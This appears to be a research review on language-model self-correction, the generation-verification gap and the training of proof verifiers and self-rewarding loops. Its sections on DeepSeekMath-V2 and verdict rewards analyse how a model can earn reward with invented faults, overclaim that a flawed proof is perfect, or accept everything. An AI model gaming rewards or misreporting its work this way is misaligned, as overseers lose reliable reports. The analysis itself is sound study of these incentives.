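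If a model's initial accuracy is 50%, self-correction improves it as long as the share of wrong answers it fixes is larger than the share of right answers it makes wrong. At 90%, the first share has to be more than nine times the second, because the model starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. The same self-correction process can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong model's.

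### Why checking might be easier than producing

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* traces self-correction to the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by trying primes in order takes 24 divisions, while checking the proposed answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check is also a different calculation from the search, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake made in the search.

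Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a prompt asks it to check that answer, it cannot do so by calculation, as it could with a multiplication. It can only draw on the same weights that produced "Sydney". It might change its answer when questioned, but it has no better grounds for the new answer than for the old one.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the first kind of case computational and the second factual. It adds an aesthetic kind, in which a model prefers writing that is better than it can produce, as a reader may recognise a great play without being able to write one.

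### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition into a measurement. A model $f$ answers each question 128 times. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, scores every answer, and a filter keeps those that score well. If $J$ is average accuracy and $f_g$ stands for the answers that survive the filter, the generation-verification gap is

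$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

Suppose that 64 of the 128 answers to a question are right, and that the filter keeps 80 answers, 56 of them right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, a gap of 20 points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, here 50 points, which gives a relative gap of 40%. This adjusts for starting accuracy, since a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

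A model's accuracy at judging answers can't replace the gap as a measure, because a model that calls every answer wrong scores well when most answers are wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more loosely, counting it as positive whenever some rule for picking one answer out of several beats a single answer. Majority voting can meet that condition without the model judging any answers, so a reported gap means little without knowing how the answers were picked.

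On a set of factual questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for all four sizes of the Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. They also tested the models on small Sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve. The largest model solved 9% of them and gained 17 points from filtering, but the three smaller ones gained essentially nothing. A model can be unable to check answers to a task even when checking them is easy in theory.

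The result on facts needs a qualification, because models can recognise half-learned facts more reliably than they can produce them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, their ability to recognise it held up better than their ability to produce it. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Given one right and one wrong score for such a game, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases and only the wrong one in about 2%.

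The two findings are compatible, mainly because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied altered scores, while the models in *Mind the Gap* judged answers they had just produced and presumably already found plausible. Plausible errors are harder to reject. When Davidson and colleagues asked frontier models about weekly music charts, the models rejected a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later less often than they rejected a random song from the top ten. In another experiment, the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version. The models then gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so they would have passed either in a check.

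### The sceptical case

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), the automated-planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues question whether checking an answer is easier than producing one for a language model. They argue that this claim comes from complexity theory, which compares how many steps algorithms need, and that the comparison is irrelevant to a language model to the extent that it retrieves approximate matches from its training instead of running an algorithm. Song and colleagues explain their Sudoku result in a similar way, saying that the smaller models had probably seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku.

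A second objection is that a critic with the generator's weights has the same blind spots. As Tayal and colleagues point out in their survey, internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model never learned. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model able to correct an answer would not have given the right one at the start. On their account, the first answer is already close to the best the model can give. Asking it to look for problems adds no information about the question and may make the answer worse.

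The objection about knowledge seems right for the Sydney case. It is weaker for slips, where the model has the knowledge to answer correctly but didn't this time. The Gemma experiments on trivia gave some evidence that a model's later judgement draws on more than the process that produced the answer. So the dispute is largely about how many real errors are slips.

### The early evidence

Huang and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Earlier work had reported large gains on the same material. The difference lay in the stopping rule. In the earlier work, the program compared each answer with the reference solution and stopped as soon as the answer was right. A right answer never went back for revision, so $d$ was zero and the loop could only gain. This table gives accuracy in percent after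 up to two rounds:

| Model and questions | First answer | Model decides when to stop | Reference solution decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Huang and colleagues also objected to comparisons between methods that used different numbers of model calls. Two rounds of self-correction take five calls, which could instead produce five answers for a majority vote. With nine responses per problem, majority voting with GPT-3.5 reached 88.2% on the mathematics problems, while a debate among copies of the model reached 83.0%. In a sentence-writing task, part of the reported gain came from a poor first prompt. When they put the full instructions in that prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered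 the score to 75.1%.

Kambhampati and colleagues found a similar weakness in planning. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) used Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The system solved 55 of 100 problems with a language model as critic, slightly more than without critique, and 88 with VAL, a program that checks plans exactly. The model critic's main fault was accepting incorrect plans. The follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that self-critique often did worse than a single guess. A model could also get good results without critique by guessing many times while an exact checker picked out any correct solution. This suggests that the benefit came more from the checker's reliable verdicts than from its advice.

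Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, presented at the AAAI conference, tested whether models could choose among their own answers without revising them. Each model wrote several answers to a question and chose the best, and the researchers compared its choice with an answer picked at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's choice had no statistically reliable advantage. A small advantage may still exist, because the choices of the strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B, scored slightly higher than random picks on nearly every task. The sampling also favoured highly probable answers, and when all the candidates agree, choosing among them can't do better than picking at random.

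### What later models changed

Bohnet and colleagues at DeepMind returned to Blocksworld with models from 2024. When each model was its own only critic, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 68% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A vote among five critiques brought Gemini close to the accuracy it reached with an exact checker. The smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve on these puzzles. On a harder set of delivery problems, Gemini rose from 18.9% to 32.8%.

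Better models probably explain only part of the change from 2023. The critique prompt listed the preconditions of every action (for example, the hand can't lift a block with another on top) and included instructions to go through the actions in order, check each precondition and write down the resulting state. Following this procedure is much more like multiplying 89 by 97 than judging whether a plan looks sound, but many questions have no such list of conditions to check.

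*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine and other loops on recent models, using 170 competition mathematics problems in seven settings, some with the model's extended reasoning switched on. Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5.4 Mini without extended reasoning gained the most, rising from 22.9% to 39.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning, which had the highest initial accuracy, fell from 88.8% to 83.5%. At 88.8% accuracy, the share of wrong answers a model corrects must be about eight times the share of right answers it makes wrong to keep accuracy from falling.

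In the same results, switching on light reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy from 22.9% to 50.6%, well above what Self-Refine achieved without reasoning. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 44.1% to 88.8%, while Self-Refine alone raised it to only 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy hardly changed with either. Some of the improvement that used to come from a critique loop may now happen before the model gives its first answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that training for reasoning weakens a model's ability to improve its own answers, though it strengthens improvement across model families. Self-Refine can still help when reasoning is on, however, and it added another ten points to GPT-5.4 Mini's accuracy with light reasoning.

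### The self-correction blind spot

A model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error in two positions. In one version the user's message contains the wrong statement, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement stands in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continues from there. If it recovers only in the first version, the knowledge was available. Tsui defines the blind spot as

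$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This means the models' correction rate was 64.5% lower for errors in their own replies than for errors in a user's message, not that they missed 64.5% of their own errors. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message and 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of about 65%. Self-attribution bias is a similar effect, in which a model's rating of a text depends on whether the text appears in a user's message or in the model's own reply.

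Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In the usual collections of model answers, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction, while in two large collections of reasoning traces the typical example contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 such traces cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89% without any training. But every item in these test sets contains an error, so they can't be used to measure how many right answers a model would abandon after "Wait" is added.

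The planted errors are also easier to fix than natural ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made without any sign of noticing and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which Tsui reads as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or presenting the mistakes as the user's may not have been enough to reveal them. Moving an answer into a new message would therefore help a model catch only a modest share of its real mistakes.

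### Choosing among eight answers

Choosing among finished answers tests the model's judgement without the risk that a revision makes things worse. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports such a test on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers that a program can grade exactly. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem and then picked one. At least one solution was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%), so on 11 problems it chose a wrong answer when it had already produced a right one.

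Jain calculates that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible improvement from sampling for GPT-5.4-mini and 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash. If the possible improvement runs from the accuracy of a single answer to the 54.7% a perfect judge would reach, GPT-5.4-mini would get about 35% right with one attempt. Its generation-verification gap, as Song and colleagues define it, would then be positive, at around seven points. The "cliff" is the remaining distance to a perfect judge. Majority voting didn't close it because the wrong answers varied so much and the right one was often in a minority.

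An outside verifier helped only if it was at least as capable as the generator. A stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, those are net changes of three problems and two, which would be weak evidence on their own. But the direction agrees with *Mind the Gap*, where the gap grew with the strength of the verifier and shrank with the strength of the generator, whose remaining errors are harder to spot. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* also found that verification helps less as the two models become more alike.

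Jain also reports that the cliff was wider for the stronger generator and calls it a structural ceiling on self-improvement. Results from two model families on one kind of problem aren't enough to establish a ceiling, or to show that the cliff widens as models become more capable. The safer conclusion is that a model that generates good answers isn't necessarily as good at judging them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports the same persistent asymmetry in recent models.

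### What happens inside the model

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for error detection in models' activations. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models and let each continue. The reasoning often reached a wrong conclusion because of the error, but the model then gave the correct final answer. In one example, the reasoning ended at $20 and the final answer was $18, which was correct. Three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55% to 78% of the school mathematics problems, and explicitly corrected the error in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected itself explicitly.

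To check whether the models had remembered the answers, Phan and colleagues tested them on unpublished problems. To check whether the models had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem from scratch, the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. The pattern persisted in both tests.

They then compared activations during the final answer in two kinds of run, one with sound reasoning and one with a planted error, both ending in the right answer. The average difference between the two is a single direction in the activations, which they call the critique vector. When they translated it into tokens, "Wait", "Nope" and the Chinese for "but actually" ranked high. Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its recovery from planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered recovery to just over 50%. This is good evidence that the direction affects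 correction rather than merely correlating with it. In a few cases, adding it also made a model reject sound solutions, so it may partly encode a tendency to object.

Models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On ordinary problems, every model reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in less than 2% of all cases. Among only the problems where the reasoning was wrong, the rate was at most about one in nine. This fits the sceptics' argument. A planted "3 + 4 = 6" gives the model a conflict to detect because the model would calculate a different answer itself, but an error from its own calculation may create no such conflict. Accordingly, adding the vector brought only small gains on ordinary benchmarks.

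### When an untrained critique is worth its cost

Developers can test whether a correction loop improves accuracy by measuring, on a few hundred labelled examples, how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it damages. Suppose it corrects 20% of wrong answers and damages 5% of right ones. Accuracy rises by five points for a generator that starts at 60%, but falls by two and a half points for one that starts at 90%. A developer who has measured only the corrections cannot predict this difference. The five-point gain also has to exceed what the extra calls could achieve if used another way, such as for longer reasoning or for generating several answers and taking a vote.

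Self-correction is most promising when the critique can follow a definite procedure that differs from the way the model found the answer. *BiVerify* first puts the answer back into the conditions of the problem, then checks the reasoning step by step, using programs for the exact algebra and arithmetic. It corrected 40.3% of wrong answers and made 4.1% of right ones wrong. The figures for ProgCo, an earlier loop that checks answers with programs the model writes, were 9.4% and 3.7%. Zou and colleagues didn't give the two methods the same number of internal calls, and the mathematical tools are more reliable than any unaided critic could be at the same work, so the comparison is better evidence for well-designed checks than for self-criticism.

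When the model may have a fact wrong, running a search or checking the source document is a better use of money than another round of reflection. If the generator is already strong, a developer can send the answers the model objects to for an outside check instead of letting the model rewrite them. A false objection then leads to an unnecessary review but leaves the right answer intact. If the objections are too unreliable even for that, the remaining option is to train the critic, as DeepSeek did for its proof-writing system DeepSeekMath-V2.

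## Training an evaluator on outside verdicts

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a single model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and grades them. Rewarding a model for matching a reference answer doesn't work for theorems, which have no final answer. Even when a problem has one, a model can reach it by bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often judge proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws. They started training with mathematicians' scores as the outside verdicts.

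### Learning to score a proof

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote solutions and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and error-prone. Mathematicians then scored a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or serious gap.

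The verifier is a language model that receives the problem, the proof and the grading rules, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults it finds and ends with a score. If the mathematicians gave the proof a score of $s$ and the verifier gives $s'$, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

as long as its response follows the required format. For a worthless proof, a score of 0.5 earns half the reward and a score of 1 earns nothing.

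### Right scores for the wrong reasons

Because this reward depends only on the score, a verifier can earn full reward even if the faults it reports are invented. If a proof deserves 0 for an error in its last step, an analysis that gives it 0 for an imaginary error in the first step earns as much as a correct one. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar example from a verifier without special training. The problem was to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ is not divisible by 4. The right count is 48, the solution gave 54, and the verifier returned "incorrect". But in its written feedback, the verifier recalculated the count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concluded that the solution was correct. A reward for verdicts alone would give this response full reward, although a generator that followed the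 feedback would keep its wrong answer.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. Experts judged 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral problems and located the errors in each. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. Another language model judged whether the reasons matched, and it agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time.

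DeepSeek dealt with the problem by grading the critiques as well. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. It checks whether each fault in the analysis exists and whether the faults justify the score. An analysis whose faults are all imaginary gets 0. One that mixes real and imaginary faults gets 0.5, and so does one with real faults but a score that doesn't fit them. With this quality score as $R_{\text{meta}}$, the verifier's reward becomes

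$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

The verifier now earns no reward for a correct score if its reasons are entirely made up. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Both quality figures are ratings from the meta-verifier, which was also used to reward the verifier during training. They are good evidence that the verifier learned to write analyses the meta-verifier rates highly, but weaker evidence that mathematicians would see an improvement of the same size.

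The meta-verifier checks the faults that an analysis names but doesn't look for ones it missed. Its instructions treat an analysis that lists no faults as sound, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This simplifies its task, because checking a named fault is easier than finding one. Only the score term penalizes omissions, and only when they change the score. An analysis that calls a worthless proof perfect earns nothing, but one that names only one of two fatal errors earns full reward, because the proof deserves 0 either way. The missed error hardly matters when deciding whether to accept the proof, but it might matter to a generator trying to repair it.

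### Teaching the generator to grade itself

Shao and colleagues then used the finished verifier to train a proof generator, whose only reward at first was the verifier's score for its proof. The generator could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but when asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. This leniency resembles self-attribution bias, but the verifier had also been specially trained to judge proofs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

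In the next stage of training, the generator writes a proof and then an assessment under the same rules as the verifier. The verifier scores the proof, and a meta-verification step scores the critique in the assessment. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times\left(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\right),$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof and $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own grade comes to it. If the format is right, four simple cases work out as follows:

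| Proof | Generator's own grade | From the proof | From self-grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed (0) | 0, with real faults named | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Perfect (1) | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Perfect (1) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

The generator earns some reward for admitting failure, but too little to make failing on purpose worthwhile. Suppose it has a 10% chance of writing a perfect proof and otherwise writes a worthless one. If it tries, always grades itself 0, and lists any real faults, its reward averages 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a deliberately bad proof.

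The penalty for overclaiming is smaller when a proof is nearly right. For a proof that scores 0.5, the total is 0.62 if the generator assesses it accurately and 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect. A generator might be most inclined to overlook a fault when the proof is nearly right.

The self-assigned grade is also not a probability. If a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, a grade of 1 earns an average $R_{\text{score}}$ of 0.6, while a grade of 0.5 earns 0.5. The generator therefore earns the most by claiming perfection, whereas the Brier penalty in RLCR would reward it for reporting 60%. The meta-verification rules also favor claiming perfection, because such a claim lists no faults and so passes automatically. Suppose the proof is 70% likely to be worthless, but the generator has only a one-in-three chance of naming the real error. Grading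 itself 0 would earn about 0.23 of the available self-grading reward on average, while claiming perfection would earn 0.30. The generator may therefore grade itself 1 even when it estimates that the proof is probably wrong, because it can't identify the error.

The prompt gives the generator the grading rules and states that the worst possible response is a wrong solution presented as correct. It also warns, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" The warning is true only for errors the verifier can find. If the verifier misses an error, a false claim of perfection earns the full reward. The generator therefore learns the mathematicians' standard only to the extent that the verifier has learned it.

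### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues first ran the verifier several times on each proof to point human graders to possible faults. They then automated the whole procedure:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the system runs $m$ meta-verifications, and a majority must confirm the fault.
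3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score pass, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault is confirmed in any analysis, it receives 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but do not give a rate of agreement.

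The procedure can produce labels that are more accurate than a single verdict from the verifier. If one analysis has a 20% chance of catching an error, eight independent analyses have an 83% chance that at least one will catch it. Training on the resulting label then helps the verifier find such errors in one attempt. But analyses by the same model are not independent, and if the verifier never detects an error, running more analyses won't help. The faulty proof then gets a label of 1, and the next round trains the verifier to accept it. Meta-verification can't prevent this because it only checks faults reported in an analysis. The meta-verifier is also a learned judge and can be wrong.

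A proof checker can supply labels that don't share the model's blind spots. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label every step of 10,634 proofs in ordinary language. Only the labelling requires Lean, and the trained verifier reads ordinary proofs without it. The labels may be reliable but cover a limited range of errors, since the faulty examples all come from mistakes that Claude models made. *LeanPRM* also doesn't compare its verifier with one trained on the same proofs labelled by a language model, so some of its gains may come from practice on proofs in general rather than from Lean's labels.

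Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs. The experts marked every error and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof is often not the fatal one. The hard cases chosen for annotation were mostly faulty, so training on them alone would have taught the verifier to reject too many proofs. To prevent this, they added about 1,200 sound proofs, which they made by having models repair faulty ones as the experts suggested. The system accepts a proof only if eight separate runs of the verifier all accept it, and it judged held-out proofs considerably better than GPT-5.5 did.

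Without this training, a model that writes proofs well can still be poor at rejecting bad ones. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote acceptable proofs for 59% of the undergraduate problems, the second-best result. As a judge, it accepted 96% of valid proofs but also 62% of invalid ones.

### What the results rest on

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used the final model in a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. The system then paired the best proofs with analyses, mostly ones that reported faults, and the model rewrote the proofs to address them. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

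Some of the published results come from human graders, and others from the system's own evaluators:

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest: 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025: five of six problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: four of six solved, part of a fifth | Mathematicians |
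| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems: ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half and competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts for its own proofs |
| 91 in-house problems: better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The system's verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist: proofs improve over successive revisions | The system's verifier |
| Quality of critiques: from 0.85 to 0.96 | The meta-verifier |

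The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The comparison on the in-house problems is the least convincing, because DeepSeek's generator had been trained to score well with this kind of verifier and its rivals had not. A stylistic habit that the verifier happened to reward would give DeepSeek an advantage there. The contest results avoid this problem, but they measure the whole search and provide little evidence of how far to trust a single self-assigned grade.

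Shao and colleagues report that the proofs that fully solved a contest problem passed all 64 checks, and that where the model fell short, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof, as a useful self-evaluator should. But this is limited evidence, because the three contests have 24 problems in total and the model fully solved 20 of them, leaving only four failures in which it could have accepted a faulty proof. Kong and colleagues found over-acceptance in other models only when they tested hundreds of invalid proofs.

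### Training both roles on checkable answers

Training a self-evaluator takes no expert graders when the problems have reference answers. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a single run of reinforcement learning to train one model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own solutions. The reference answers determined the reward for both tasks. The model judged stored solutions from its recent training steps, so that it practised on the kinds of mistakes it was currently making.

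A simple reward for correct verdicts worked badly because, as the model improved, most of its solutions were right and it could do well by saying "yes" to nearly everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore weighted the reward by how many solutions to the same problem were right and wrong. With $G$ solutions, of which $G_c$ are right and $G_i$ are wrong, a correct "yes" earns $2G_i/G$ and a correct "no" earns $2G_c/G$. If six of eight solutions are right, a correct "yes" earns 0.5 and a correct "no" earns 1.5. Accepting all eight then averages 0.375 per solution, compared with 0.75 under the simple reward. Rejecting all eight also averages 0.375, while judging each one correctly averages 0.75.

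Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in judging its own solutions to MATH500, a standard set of competition-style problems, from 73.2% to 87.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 38.0% to 56.7% on the harder AIME problems. Giving every solution the same verdict would have come close to both trained models' accuracy. The larger model solved about 84% of the MATH500 problems, so accepting every solution would have been right about 84% of the time. The smaller one solved about 43% of the AIME problems, so rejecting every solution would have been right about 57% of the time.

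The better evidence comes from choosing among several answers. With 16 solutions per problem, Zhang, Xu and colleagues took a vote in which each solution counted for $1+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the probability of "yes" when the model judges it and $\alpha$ sets how much that judgement matters. The weighted vote beat an ordinary majority vote in nine of ten comparisons, and raised the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 from 52.0% to 57.7%. So the model's verdicts helped identify the right answers. But the advantage depended on $\alpha$. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 93.6% with $\alpha=0.1$ but 91.0% with $\alpha=1$, the same as the majority vote.

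A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the majority vote. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that specialised training had changed the generator's solutions so much that a reward model trained on ordinary solutions could no longer identify good ones. If so, that is a reason to train a self-evaluator alongside the generator, even though the two may then miss the same errors. But they tested only one outside model in this comparison, and a stronger one might have done better.

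This method takes fewer resources than DeepSeek's, but the model learns less from it. The reward depends only on the verdict, not the reasons, so the model can still earn it by rejecting a wrong solution for an imaginary fault. The method also needs problems with answers that a program can match, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues didn't test it on code or agents.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compared training only on answers with training only on verdicts, using Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Answer training raised the smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions only from 45.6% to 45.9%, while verdict training raised it to 62.3%. For the largest model, the two gave nearly equal accuracy, at 68.8% and 69.5%, so the choice between them may matter less in larger models.

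More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as those trained only to produce them. The largest model averaged 38.4% when trained to judge and 38.9% when trained to solve, and the judging version used about a quarter of the tokens. One explanation is that a model that can recognise mistakes stops rechecking work that is already right. In a separate test with planted errors, the model trained on verdicts did recover from them more often.

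The training schedule also made a difference. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains solving and verifying in the same updates. *Learning to Self-Verify* found that alternating between periods of each worked better than mixing them in every step. For the largest model, alternating averaged 40.3% and mixing averaged 37.2%. All of these results are for small models on mathematics.

### Tasks without a right answer

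An essay or a piece of advice has no reference answer, and the usual outside verdict is a person's choice between two responses. This worsens the problem of right verdicts with bad reasons, because a random guess matches the person's choice half of the time. Training on choices alone will therefore often reward a worthless critique. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, adapted the idea of grading critiques to this setting. Of their 60,000 pairs of responses, 12,000 came with a written explanation of the person's choice. They used these to train MetaCritic, an evaluator of critiques, and applied it to the other 48,000 pairs as well.

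MetaCritic lists the points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. It then marks each point as covered correctly, missing or misstated. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the three counts, the quality of the critique is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

A critique that covers three of five points, omits one and misstates one scores 0.67. If it omitted two and misstated none, it would score 0.75, because a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, MetaCritic penalises a critique for what it leaves out. A critique earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to $q$ if it supports the right choice, and nothing if it supports the wrong one, however good it is.

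Training Gemma 3 12B this way raised its average score on seven tests of judgement to 70.3, compared with 67.4 for training on choices alone. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus for critique quality, the share of correct choices that were based on unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones. A small model trained against the *EnGRICH* judge improved from 84.8 to 87.1 on a standard test of following instructions, while one trained against the judge that had learned from choices alone fell to 83.7.

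Grading the reasons separately from the verdict seems to carry over from proofs to writing. On LitBench, a test of judgement about creative writing, the *EnGRICH* model scored 69.6, about three points more than with training on choices alone. How well the method works probably depends on what the critique is about. A meta-verifier can check the claim that an essay's second paragraph contradicts its fourth, much as it would check a step in a proof, but there may be nothing definite to check in the claim that the prose is flat. The outside verdict also means something different for writing. Two mathematicians will usually agree on whether a step follows, but two readers may reasonably prefer different stories, and an evaluator trained on their choices learns their tastes.

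Some open-ended tasks have parts that an exact checker can verify, and *LeanPRM* suggests using test suites for code and simulators for science the way it used Lean. For the rest, developers often break quality down into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one by one. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks where correctness isn't yes or no, but as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, it makes training depend strongly on the verifier's quality. *EvoRubric* (2026) has the model propose the criteria itself during training. A meta-verifier screens them for errors, unsupported requirements and repetition, but it is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, so that step uses no outside verdict.

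## Training a model on its own verdicts

Some training methods use no outside verdicts. A model writes several answers to a question, judges them itself, and learns to produce more answers like the ones it preferred. Unlabelled questions are plentiful, so this could continue after the graders and reference answers run out. But when the model wrongly prefers an answer, it also learns to produce more answers like that one.

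### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the basic algorithm:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The same model, now with a grading prompt, scores each response.
3. The program pairs a response that scored well with one that scored badly.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.
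5. The updated model starts the next round, as both writer and judge.

After three rounds, Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. Its grading also improved, although the loop never trained it on grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods did poorly in mathematics and instead has the model judge individual reasoning steps.

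*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgements, and the better and worse judgements form further pairs for DPO. This brought the grades of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model closer to those of human judges and GPT-4. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the meta-judge relies on the model's own assessment of its judgements.

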